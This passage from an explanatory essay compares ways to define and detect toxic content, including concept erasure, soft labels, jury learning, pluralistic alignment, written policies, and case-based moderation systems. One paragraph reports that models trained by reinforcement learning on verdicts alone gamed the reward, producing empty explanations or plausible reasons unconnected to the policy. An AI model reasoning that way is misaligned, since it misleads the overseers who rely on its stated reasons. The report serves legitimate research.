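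An ordinary perpendicular projection would have set the first number to its average, 2, for all four texts. That also makes the averages equal, but the average squared distance is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE's distance is smaller because the two numbers tend to rise together, so it can keep the part of the first number that the second predicts and discard only the rest.

The researchers tested the method on short biographies, from which they erased the person's gender. A linear classifier could then do no better than chance at guessing gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased grammatical information from every layer of several language models, which made the models much worse at predicting text, whereas erasing random directions had little effect. They did not test toxicity, but they asked for experiments on concepts narrower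 than parts of speech, which would include toxicity.

The guarantee covers convex losses, but not every measure that people call accuracy. Suppose that after erasure three toxic texts sit at 0, 3 and 3 on some line, and three non-toxic texts all sit at 2. Both groups average 2, so the theorem applies, yet a threshold at 2.5 classifies five of the six texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows more generally that a linear score can still be useful when the group averages are equal, as measured by AUROC, which is how often the score ranks a toxic text above a non-toxic one.

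The guarantee also applies only to the texts as a whole. Toxic and non-toxic texts could have equal averages overall and still differ in one direction when they are about religion and in the opposite direction when they are about football. Something similar may have happened with the biographies. Erasing gender reduced the classifier's unequal treatment of men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 on the researchers' measure, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the altered data. Finally, the layers of a language model are not linear, so a later layer might recover what a linear predictor cannot. The researchers suspect that nobody can block every nonlinear method without ruining the data, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

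The argument from a shared core has another problem, which better mathematics would not fix. People can agree on every labelled example and still disagree about the resulting edit. Suppose a developer sets Z to 1 only for texts that every rater called toxic, so that nobody could object to the labels. Erasing a direction still changes every activation with a component along it, whatever the text. If most of the unanimous examples contain swearing, the direction will largely represent swearing. The edited model will then swear less at strangers, but also less in friendly conversation, fiction and quotation, while a courteous argument for expelling a minority may be almost unaffected.

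## The case for representing the people who disagree

People who want a system to represent the raters think the problem starts when a developer combines the labels, before anyone edits a model. They argue that a toxicity label records one person's judgment of a text, so a system that learns from these labels should keep track of whose judgments they are. In the notation above, this means keeping r in t(x, c, r, p).

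In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) ask whose labels a machine learning system should learn to imitate. Developers who train on majority votes are choosing the largest group in whatever pool of raters they happened to hire, often without realizing it.

Suppose that one fifth of the raters belong to the group that a text targets. Of these, 80% call the text toxic, while only 25% of the other raters do. The pooled share is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.36, so a site with a 50% threshold lets the text through even though most of the targeted group objects, because that group is a minority of the raters. Small panels make this worse. If five randomly chosen raters see each text, about a third of texts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) get no rater from that group.

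Majority votes can also produce inconsistent labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase. Most raters of one sentence find the phrase offensive, and most raters of the other do not. Every rater may have been consistent, but the majority labels contradict each other, and a systematic difference between people becomes noise in the model's training data.

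Proponents cite evidence that groups of raters can disagree in regular ways. Waseem found that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Patton and colleagues found that people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience when labelling them and reached different judgments from graduate students. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority voting as discriminating between demographic groups, typically in favour of a Western, White, male perspective. Whom the vote favours, though, must depend on who the raters are. In the data Gordon and colleagues used, the average panel was 74% White, but the test set had more female raters than male ones.

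### Soft labels

The simplest remedy is a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each category. The text in the example gets 0.36 for toxic and 0.64 for non-toxic. Jigsaw's target score of 0.7 for a comment that seven of ten raters call toxic is also a soft label.

Let q be the share of raters who call a text toxic and p the probability that the model assigns to "toxic". A common training penalty is

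−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p = q. A majority vote turns 0.36 into 0 and so pushes the model towards certainty that the text is harmless. The soft label pushes it towards 0.36.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained the same classifier on majority-vote labels and on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each category. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each marked by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two chose hate speech and one chose offensive, the soft label is 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. Accuracy was almost the same with either kind of label, at about 80% when the three raters had agreed and about 58% when they had not. On posts that had divided the raters between hate speech and offensive, soft labels lowered the classifier's average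 confidence in its wrong answers from 0.71 to 0.65.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that soft labels fail to recover the information that majority voting discards. But they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the majority of the three raters, which limits how well any method can score on contested posts. Suppose 60% of a population would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. When three random people split over such a post, the majority chooses "hate speech" only 60% of the time. Even a model that represented the population's views exactly could be right no more than 60% of the time in these cases.

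A more basic limit of soft labels, as Gordon and colleagues point out, is that they don't record who disagrees. If 36% of annotators call a text toxic, they could be four fifths of a targeted group and a quarter of everyone else, or 36% of both. An operator might well want to treat the two cases differently.

### One output for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues predict each rater's label separately and combine the predictions only at the last step. In their main method, the predictions for all raters share an encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. Each rater has a separate output layer, which predicts that person's label from the vector. Most raters see only a fraction of the texts, so training penalizes errors only where a rater's label exists. To get a single label for a text, the researchers take a majority vote over the predicted labels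 of all the raters, including those who never saw it.

They tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. About three raters labelled each post, and the average rater labelled about 4,800 posts.

| Model | F1 against the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158.4 |
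| Shared encoder, one joint output layer | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Shared encoder, an output layer for each rater | 59.5 | 22.3 |

F1 scores here range from 0 to 100. Separate models did worst, presumably because each could learn from only one person's labels. A shared encoder learns to process text using everyone's labels, and the extra output layers added less than two minutes to training.

The best method raised fewer false alarms than the ordinary model but missed more hateful posts. Judged by the majority's labels, 59% of the posts it flagged were hateful, compared with 50% for the ordinary model, and it caught 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69%. One post it missed was "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" All the human raters of that post had called it hateful, but only 44% of the labels the method predicted for it were "hateful". Modeling raters separately does not automatically protect the targets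 of hateful posts.

Its clearer benefit is a better measure of the model's uncertainty. If a share s of the predicted labels is "hateful", their variance is s(1 − s), which is 0 when the predictions are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. This variance averaged 0.049 when the model agreed with the majority of raters and 0.170 when it did not. It also tracked the actual disagreement among raters more closely than standard measures of model confidence did, so an operator could use it to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

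The method needs many labels from each person. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested it on comments that 82 people had labelled for emotions, and it did better than the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. When they dropped the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, although the ranges of results still largely overlapped.

Muhumuza and colleagues had worse results with 106 raters, some of whom had labelled as few as 50 training posts. Accuracy fell to 55% on disputed posts, and from 45% to 25% on disputed posts whose majority label was "offensive". However, they averaged all 106 outputs, which they acknowledge merges the judgments the method had kept separate. The experiment is a fair test of the usual way of combining the outputs, but it shows little about how well each output represented its rater.

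### Choosing a jury

Jury learning also predicts every rater's label, but lets the person using the system choose whose predictions count. Gordon and colleagues borrowed the idea from recommender systems, which predict how a particular viewer would rate a film. Their model combines a vector for the text, a vector for the individual rater, and vectors for the groups the rater belongs to. The group vectors help when a rater has labeled few examples, and the individual vector captures how the rater differs from others in those groups.

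The user then fills a jury of, say, twelve seats. They can reserve a seat for someone with one or more characteristics, such as a Black woman, or for a specific person in the data. The system draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their labels for the new text, and combines those labels into a verdict. It repeats this with different matching raters, 100 times in the experiments, and returns the median verdict.

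In the example above, a jury drawn half from the targeted group and half from the other raters gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 52.5%. The site now flags the text, which it would have passed at 36%, even though no rater's judgment has changed. If the targeted group held only five of the twelve seats, the result would be 47.9%, so the verdict depends on the sixth seat. Jury learning includes a search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision.

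The 52.5% figure is an average over possible juries. If jurors vote independently, 44% of juries with six members from each side would have a majority for "toxic", 27% would tie, and 29% would have a majority against. The median jury splits six to six, so a close verdict like this one also depends on how the operator treats a tie. It is therefore useful to see the spread of juries as well as the result.

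Gordon and colleagues trained their jury learning system on the dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20. On new comments, the system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. The ordinary classifier's error also differed more between groups. It was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for jury learning.

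The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries for a fictional platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members that the original panels had. Using these juries instead of an ordinary classifier changed an average of 13.6% of verdicts. The changes tended to be on more contested comments. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46% of the time when the verdict changed and 37% when it did not.

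The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes verdicts in practice, and that the system predicts the chosen raters' judgments more accurately than an ordinary classifier does. It does not show that the new verdicts are better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they leave open who should be allowed to pick the jurors.

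### Raters and targets

A sensible jury for one comment may be a poor one for the next. Moderators might want more women to judge a comment about women and more Muslims to judge one about Islam. Jury learning allows such rules, but someone has to write them. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, instead build the relation between rater and target into the model. (MTL stands for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several related tasks together.)

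For a text x, a rater from group a and a target group t, their model computes

z = h(x) + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ
score = gₐ(z) + gₜ(z).

Here h(x) is the text's vector, and eₐ and eₜ are learned vectors for the rater's group and the target group. The matrices Wₐ and Wₜ map the group vectors to the size of h(x). Each rater group and each target group has its own output layer, gₐ or gₜ, and a final step turns the summed scores into probabilities. An Asian rater's label for a text that targets Black people updates only the shared parameters, the rater parameters for Asian people, and the target parameters for Black people. Because both output layers take the combined vector z as input, the effect of a rater's group can still vary with the target group.

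The sum keeps the model small. Twenty rater groups and twenty target groups need 40 sets of parts, whereas a separate output for every pair would need 400. The sum also helps with pairs that have few examples. The main source, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, provided 50,729 cases across four racial groups. White raters judging texts about Black people accounted for 18,545 of these, while Asian raters judging texts about Asian people accounted for only 621.

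Once the model is trained, the operator chooses a weight π(a, t) for each rater group when the target is t. The weights for one target add up to 1, and the prediction is

P(toxic | x, t) = Σₐ π(a, t) · P(toxic | x, a, t).

With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the text in the running example scores 0.36. Equal weights give 0.525, and putting all the weight on the targeted group gives 0.8. The operator can switch between these weightings without retraining.

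The model's F1 score, averaged equally over groups, was 0.65. A model given a description of the rater's group along with the text scored 0.55, and one given only the target scored 0.49. The share of toxic texts that the new model caught ranged from 53% for Asian people to 70% for Black people. This 17-point gap was smaller than the other two models' gaps of 23 and 29 points. Real platforms seldom have a human to mark the target, so the researchers also tested the new model with targets predicted by a classifier, which was 77% to 87% accurate depending on the group. The new model's F1 fell to 0.59 but was still higher than the other models' scores. It also scored highest on the comments that Gordon and colleagues had used.

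All of these results give full weight to raters from the targeted group and none to other raters. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 11,438 cases in which the rater belongs to the targeted group, and more than two thirds of them are White raters judging texts about White people. The experiments therefore give some evidence that the model can learn a targeted group's view, but they do not test equal weights or weights set by a platform's policy. Even when only raters from the targeted group counted, the model missed nearly half of the texts about Asian people that Asian raters had called toxic.

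### Groups and individuals

A critic might answer that this replaces one false consensus with several smaller ones. In the running example, one in five members of the targeted group sees nothing toxic in the text. If the system treats the view of the other 80% as the group's opinion, it assigns these people a view they reject on the basis of their race or religion. Inferring what an individual thinks from a group average is the ecological fallacy, and when the group is ethnic, most people would call the result a stereotype.

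Group membership can be a weak guide to individual judgments. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system. Ten of the 13 personal traits it examined, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, were statistically significant predictors of the ratings. Yet the traits explained only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Li and colleagues note that most of the variance lies between requests, which limits how much any trait could explain. How much culture explains is a further question.

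The usual reply is to model each rater individually. Gordon and colleagues did this and measured the difference. When they gave their system only the raters' groups, not their identities, its average error was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary classifier and 0.61 for the full system. Group membership accounted for 0.09 of the 0.29 improvement, or about a third. Their interface also shows where each juror falls among the other members of the same group, so users can see how divided the group is.

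Gupta and colleagues trained one version of their model on each group's majority label and another on the individual labels within each group. The second version did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.65 against 0.64, and the gap widened to 0.70 against 0.66 with a stronger encoder. The second version can learn that a group is split 80 to 20, but not which members are in the minority. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes clustering raters by how much they agree with one another, which would avoid starting from demographic categories.

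One drawback of modelling individuals is that a system can learn a person's judgments only if that person has labelled enough texts. The people hardest to find are often the ones whose views a majority vote leaves out. In the test set that Gordon and colleagues used, only 54 of 11,262 raters were conservative Hispanic men. Their interface does not fill a jury seat when too few raters fit the description.

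Collecting personal details also puts privacy at risk. Sexual orientation may be relevant to a jury on homophobic abuse, but a leaked record that links it to somebody's opinions could do serious harm. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues present their reliance on group membership alone as an advantage. The objections about stereotypes and privacy therefore conflict, because a system can avoid generalising about people only by knowing more about each of them.

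Developers who want the targeted group's judgments also burden its members by asking them to read abuse about themselves, repeatedly and often for little money. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting such raters, but only if they are paid fairly, warned clearly, free to decline and given mental health support.

### Data that keep the raters

These methods can't be used with a dataset that contains only final labels. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a dataset that keeps much more than that. The larger part of DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) consists of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation.

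According to *SimBench* (2025), which uses the data to test whether language models can simulate human answers, 173 people took part, balanced by gender and between the United States and India. Each question has an average of 72 answers. The data include each rater's country, age group, gender and education, and *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists race as well. Raters could answer "unsure", and they judged harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy separately, where an ordinary collection might record only "safe" or "unsafe".

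The number of ratings per conversation matters as much as the raters' personal details. If a fifth of raters belong to some group, a panel of five contains one member on average, and that member's personal taste can't be distinguished from the group's view. A panel of 72 would contain about 14. If 80% of them objected to a reply, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, which is wide but enough to distinguish 80% from 25%. Collecting so many ratings per conversation limits breadth. The 990 conversations are few for training a classifier, and raters from two countries cannot represent the rest of the world.

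### Pluralism in a model's replies

Most of the methods described so far evaluate existing text. A chatbot also has to decide what to write, for example when a user asks for a wedding toast with a joke about Scots who never buy a round. Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that represent or can adopt several value systems instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds.

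An *Overton pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer to a request, or one reply that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it. The model might write the joke, mention that some Scottish guests could find it tiresome, and offer a toast without it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen window leads to false balance, making a fringe view look as respectable as a common one.

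A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a specified perspective. It would write the joke for one audience and leave it out for another, and it could judge a borderline comment as a given community would. The objection about stereotypes also applies here, since a model told to answer "as a Scot" may produce a caricature. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be necessary to describe people by several attributes together.

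A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 36% of people would call a comment toxic, the model calls it toxic in 36% of its runs. That is useful for simulating a survey but odd for moderation, because the same comment would stay up or be removed by chance. A worse problem is that the model would sometimes give plainly toxic replies. If one person in fifty would answer a question with a slur, the model would do so one time in fifty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers.

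Advocates of pluralistic models allow safety rules to narrow the Overton window and would bar steering a model toward some attributes, such as hate speech. Each kind of pluralism therefore needs an outer limit that stays the same for every audience, and something like the shared core of toxicity is an obvious candidate. Defenders of the raters' view can accept this limit because their case concerns the texts on which people disagree.

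Ordinary safety training may work against distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared people's answers to multiple-choice surveys with those of language models before and after alignment training. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions. For questions put to Americans, the distance rose after alignment training from 0.37 to 0.53 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma 7B. It also rose in nearly every other comparison. These are old models, and the surveys covered opinions and personality, not toxicity.

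Later work has tried to train for pluralism directly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adapt a model to one user's or one group's preferences from little data. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. Standard preference training has no comparable step. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and a developer keeps only the majority's choice, the pair enters DPO just as it would if every rater had agreed.

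## The case for a written definition supplied to the model

When a jury of chosen raters decides whether a comment is toxic, nobody can look up in advance what the jury will object to. People who favour written definitions want each forum, company or court to write down what it prohibits, and a model to apply that text to whatever it judges or writes. A forum and a court can then reach opposite verdicts on "You Scots never buy a round" without either being mistaken, since each follows its own rule. In the notation above, the model keeps p, and changing the rule requires no new training.

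A written definition can work even if people disagree about toxicity, as long as they agree on what the definition implies for a given text. That agreement should be easier to reach, though how much easier depends on the definition.

### Labelling by opinion and labelling by rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021; NLP is natural language processing) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinions, so the labels amount to a very detailed survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters put their opinions aside and apply written guidelines. Jury learning needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a classifier to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones. According to Röttger and colleagues, most datasets serve neither purpose well because their makers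 did not address the raters' subjectivity.

When two raters apply the same written guidelines to a post and disagree, either someone made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the people in charge can correct both. Raters who are asked for their own opinions may disagree because they hold different values or because one of them misread the post, and nobody can tell which from the labels.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines help by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20 and having everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

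| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, and 1 again means complete agreement. The figures imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of the labels from raters with detailed guidelines, compared with about 20% in the other groups, so the raters with detailed guidelines did not agree simply by giving nearly every post the same label.

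The middle row shows that raters given a short definition agreed no better than raters who gave their own opinions, and they disagreed over much the same posts. This suggests that the one-sentence definitions Jigsaw wrote for Perspective are inadequate. A written definition has to be long to settle such disagreements. For example, the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

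High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but they might all think it's a bad rule. Röttger and colleagues answer that a written rule at least lets outsiders see which belief the labels encode, and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) would take this further by having raters record which guideline they relied on for each text. A platform that later changed one guideline could then find the labels that depend on it.

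### Rules as logical conditions

In *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, who include specialists in language technology, communication and criminal law, decline to offer yet another definition. They list five matters that the author of a definition should settle or deliberately leave open:

- which groups count as targets;
- whether attacks on a socially dominant group count, and if so on the same terms;
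- whether it matters who is speaking;
- what in the text must connect the abuse to the group, such as a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur;
- which consequences the text must be liable to have, such as violence, hatred, discrimination or insult.

"They should lock you up!" does not meet the fourth criterion, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group, because it does not refer to the group. Adding a slur would supply that reference. Khurana and colleagues also compared the definitions behind 20 English data sets and found that none took the speaker into account.

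An author can join the answers with "and", "or" and "not", which turns a definition into a logical condition. Here are a narrow rule and a broad one:

narrow(x) = x dehumanises its target AND the target is a protected group
broad(x) = x contains derogatory language about anyone

"People from that town are idiots" breaks the broad rule because "idiots" is derogatory. It doesn't break the narrow rule, since calling people stupid doesn't dehumanise them and few lists of protected groups include the residents of a town. Kennedy and colleagues, whose definition is in the overview, come close by counting regionalism as a form of hate. "People from that town are vermin" might break the narrow rule under their list, but it would not under most others.

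Khurana and colleagues work through a real case, a social media platform that wants to remove what Dutch law prohibits. In simplified form, their rule is

dutch(x) = x targets a group defined by race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, or disability
AND x refers to that group explicitly
AND (x incites violence, hatred or discrimination OR (x insults the group AND the group is not defined by gender)).

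Raters answer the conditions in order as yes-or-no questions and can usually stop at the first "no". If the speaker is a politician or an artist at work, they make a note of it and leave the consequences to a judge. The exception for gender follows the Dutch criminal code, and Khurana and colleagues call it debatable. The three rules give these verdicts:

| Text | Narrow | Broad | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
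| "People from that town are idiots" | no | yes | no |
| "Women are idiots" | no | yes | no |
| "People of that religion are idiots" | no | yes | yes |
| "People of that religion are vermin" | yes | yes | yes |
| A polite appeal not to hire people of that religion | no | no | yes |

If all dehumanising language is also derogatory, every text that breaks a narrow rule against dehumanising language also breaks a broad rule against derogatory language. Rules that nest like this can be ordered from lenient to strict, so a single score can serve both. A text scores 2 if it breaks both rules, 1 if it breaks only the broad rule and 0 otherwise. A site with the narrow rule sets its threshold at 2, and a site with the broad rule sets it at 1.

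The broad rule and the Dutch rule each prohibit something the other allows. The polite appeal breaks only the Dutch rule, and the remark about the town breaks only the broad rule. A single score therefore cannot enforce both rules, even with a separate threshold for each. Flagging the appeal under only the Dutch rule requires the Dutch threshold to be lower than the broad one, but flagging the remark under only the broad rule requires the reverse. An operator who can adjust only a threshold, as with Perspective, can make a fixed standard stricter or more lenient but cannot replace it with a different one.

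Many pairs of real definitions do not nest, meaning each covers something the other leaves out. Belgian law protects groups defined by language and Dutch law does not. Kennedy and colleagues' list of targets includes political identification but not age, while a list by ElSherief and colleagues includes age but not politics. Such differences are probably the best argument for giving a model the text of the rule, since text can express them and a single number cannot.

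### What a policy-conditioned classifier computes

A policy-conditioned model receives a written rule together with the text. Researchers at Meta describe the arrangement formally in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The input has three parts: an instruction i that describes the task, a policy p and the content x. The output is a probability of violation,

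f(i, p, x) = P(violation | i, p, x),

and the system flags the content if f(i, p, x) reaches a threshold τ. Perspective's s(x) has its rule built in, but here the rule is an input, and anyone who can edit a document can change it. The threshold stays outside the document. Engineers set it on labelled examples, according to how many false alarms and missed violations they will accept. Two companies could therefore publish the same policy and enforce it quite differently.

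The model can also write out its reasoning about the policy step by step before it gives a verdict, but Liu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this shows it really applied the rule. They trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. When the reward depended only on the final verdict, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became nearly empty. Models that had first learned from worked examples kept the proper format, but tended to give plausible reasons for the correct label that had little basis in the policy. Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no "safety compiler" that could check each step of an argument about a rule, the way a compiler checks code for errors. They had some success with a second model that graded the reasoning against a list of criteria, though its judgments are open to the same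 doubt.

The method is useful to a company whose policy keeps changing because it can work with few labeled examples. Meta takes a couple of months to train expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched ordinary training on tens of thousands.

### Training a model to read the rule

A model might be given a policy and not use it. If nearly every hate speech policy in its training data prohibits the same things, the model can learn what hate speech usually looks like and get most answers right without using the policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this using a method they call contradictory example training. CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), a 9-billion-parameter model from the company Zentropi, is trained on examples that each contain a policy,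 a text and a label. The same text appears many times with different policies, and with different labels where those policies conflict.

Suppose a comment breaks three of five policies. A model that ignores the policy it is given would have to answer the same way all five times, so it could be right at most three times. It can do better only by using the policy.

For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and toxicity, the developers wrote a moderate policy and four variations, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made small edits to each version, such as dropping one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per subject. A large language model rephrased the main variations so that CoPE could not recognise a policy by its wording.

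This requires policies that have one right answer for nearly every text. To find ambiguities, the developers had a language model paraphrase a policy. An automated labelling system built on GPT-4 then labelled the same texts under both versions, and people examined the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the procedure until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

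The finished model returns 1 or 0 and gives no reasons. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the same policies, and with ShieldGemma, a Google classifier with built-in categories of harm. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, developers' own set | 91 | 87 | 80 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos set | 84 | 84 | 82 |
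| Toxicity, meaning incivility to other participants | 90 | 75 | not published |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 |

ShieldGemma's toxicity score was not published because toxicity is outside the model's categories. The only reported result is that it performed poorly. This illustrates the drawback of a fixed list of categories, since an operator with a different definition would have to retrain the model.

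CoPE's results are good for a model that runs on a single graphics card, but the developers' own test sets favour it. Although they held back some texts and policies for testing, the test policies were variations on the same few originals, in the same format. On Ethos, which other researchers collected and labelled, CoPE only equalled GPT-4o and was 2 points ahead of ShieldGemma. All the tests were in English. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best general models can do with a policy now.

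OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is closer to CoPE in purpose. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe it as an open-weight model that takes a policy in its prompt and reasons in several steps before it classifies the text. They report no scores for it. CoPE answers in less than a fifth of a second, while gpt-oss-safeguard gives a moderator its reasoning to read. How useful that reasoning is depends on whether the stated reasons are the real ones, which was the difficulty at Meta.

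Other work suggests that the variety of training policies matters a good deal. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image models on one of five policy levels and tested them on all five. A model trained on the policy at one extreme labeled everything safe and scored 0% under the other four. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training data of a small safety model raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark that draws on the same policies, but hardly helped on two others. Both results are compatible with CoPE's, since neither study trained on contradictory policies as CoPE did. They suggest that a model that handles familiar policies well may handle a newly written one badly, so an operator with unusual rules should test the model on those rules first.

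### Retrieving the relevant passage

A detailed policy may be too long for a model to use all of it well. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps by splitting the policy into passages, searching for those most relevant to the text being classified, and giving only these to the model. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, the Contextual Policy Engine, made by the researchers' employer, Contextual AI. The system returns a verdict, the category of violation and an explanation based on the passages it found.

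Willats and colleagues first tested the system on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences built from templates, where its F1 was 0.988. The hate categories of OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.996 without access to the policy. The researchers then filled the templates with three groups that most definitions leave out: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture whose members identify with animal characters. After they added these groups to the policy's list, the system scored 0.972 on the new sentences. This is limited evidence that the system applied the revised policy, because a classifier that flags abuse of anyone would also flag abuse of the added groups. OpenAI's service with all its categories switched on scored 0.968 with no changes.

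Removing protection is a better test, because a model can pass it only by ignoring abuse that it would otherwise flag. When the researchers took furries off the list, the system gave the right answer for 456 of the 460 sentences about them. But the share of hateful sentences about Trump voters that it caught also fell, from 94% to 86%. Taking homeless people off the list had a similar effect, while taking Trump voters off it hardly affected the other two groups. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping terms in the policy document caused this. Operators would expect deleting one group from the list to change only that group's protection, so they should retest the whole policy after each edit.

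### Decided cases in place of a rule

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system built by researchers at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. The system relies only on comparing a new case with decided ones, whereas courts also use statutes.

A model first summarises each post in a fixed format that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word, and another converts the summary into a vector. The library contains up to 40,000 past posts, each with its vector zᵢ, its label yᵢ and its own threshold τᵢ. For a new post with vector z, the system finds the 16 most similar cases. Case i votes for its label only if

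cos(z, zᵢ) ≥ τᵢ,

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case is similar enough to vote, a person decides.

Suppose the system finds only three cases. A high-risk case has a similarity of 0.91 to the new post and a threshold of 0.85, so it votes. A safe case has a similarity of 0.88 but a threshold of 0.90, so it does not vote. Another high-risk case has a similarity of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.80, so it also votes. The new post is therefore high-risk by two votes to none. Cases whose risk is only implicit get higher thresholds, so they affect only very similar posts.

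When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them, and the models stay as they are. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy then exempted, for example, factual statements about one individual and posts that only gave legal information. It changed the labels of 10,000 posts. Averaged over the four levels, the results were these:

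| Method | Precision / recall before (%) | Precision / recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text alone, no examples | 50 / 50 | 46 / 46 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Class-RAG, a model that also consults cases | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

Precision is the share of a system's labels that are right, and recall is the share of posts at each level that it finds. The top row is evidence against relying on a written policy alone, although a larger model or a more detailed policy might well have done better.

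CaseLaw's small decline is less surprising given that the new policy entered the system through corrected labels. If the changed labels were spread evenly over the data, moderators had to correct about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases. The experiment shows that relabelling works and makes retraining unnecessary, but not that precedents convey a policy better than a text that took as much work to write. A small forum could also hardly start with a collection of its own, because the average F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases, compared with 83.8 for the full library.

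CaseLaw also depends indirectly on a written rule, because the moderators who label the cases follow one. The library stores the moderators' reasons, but the vote counts only their labels.

### Rules for what a model writes

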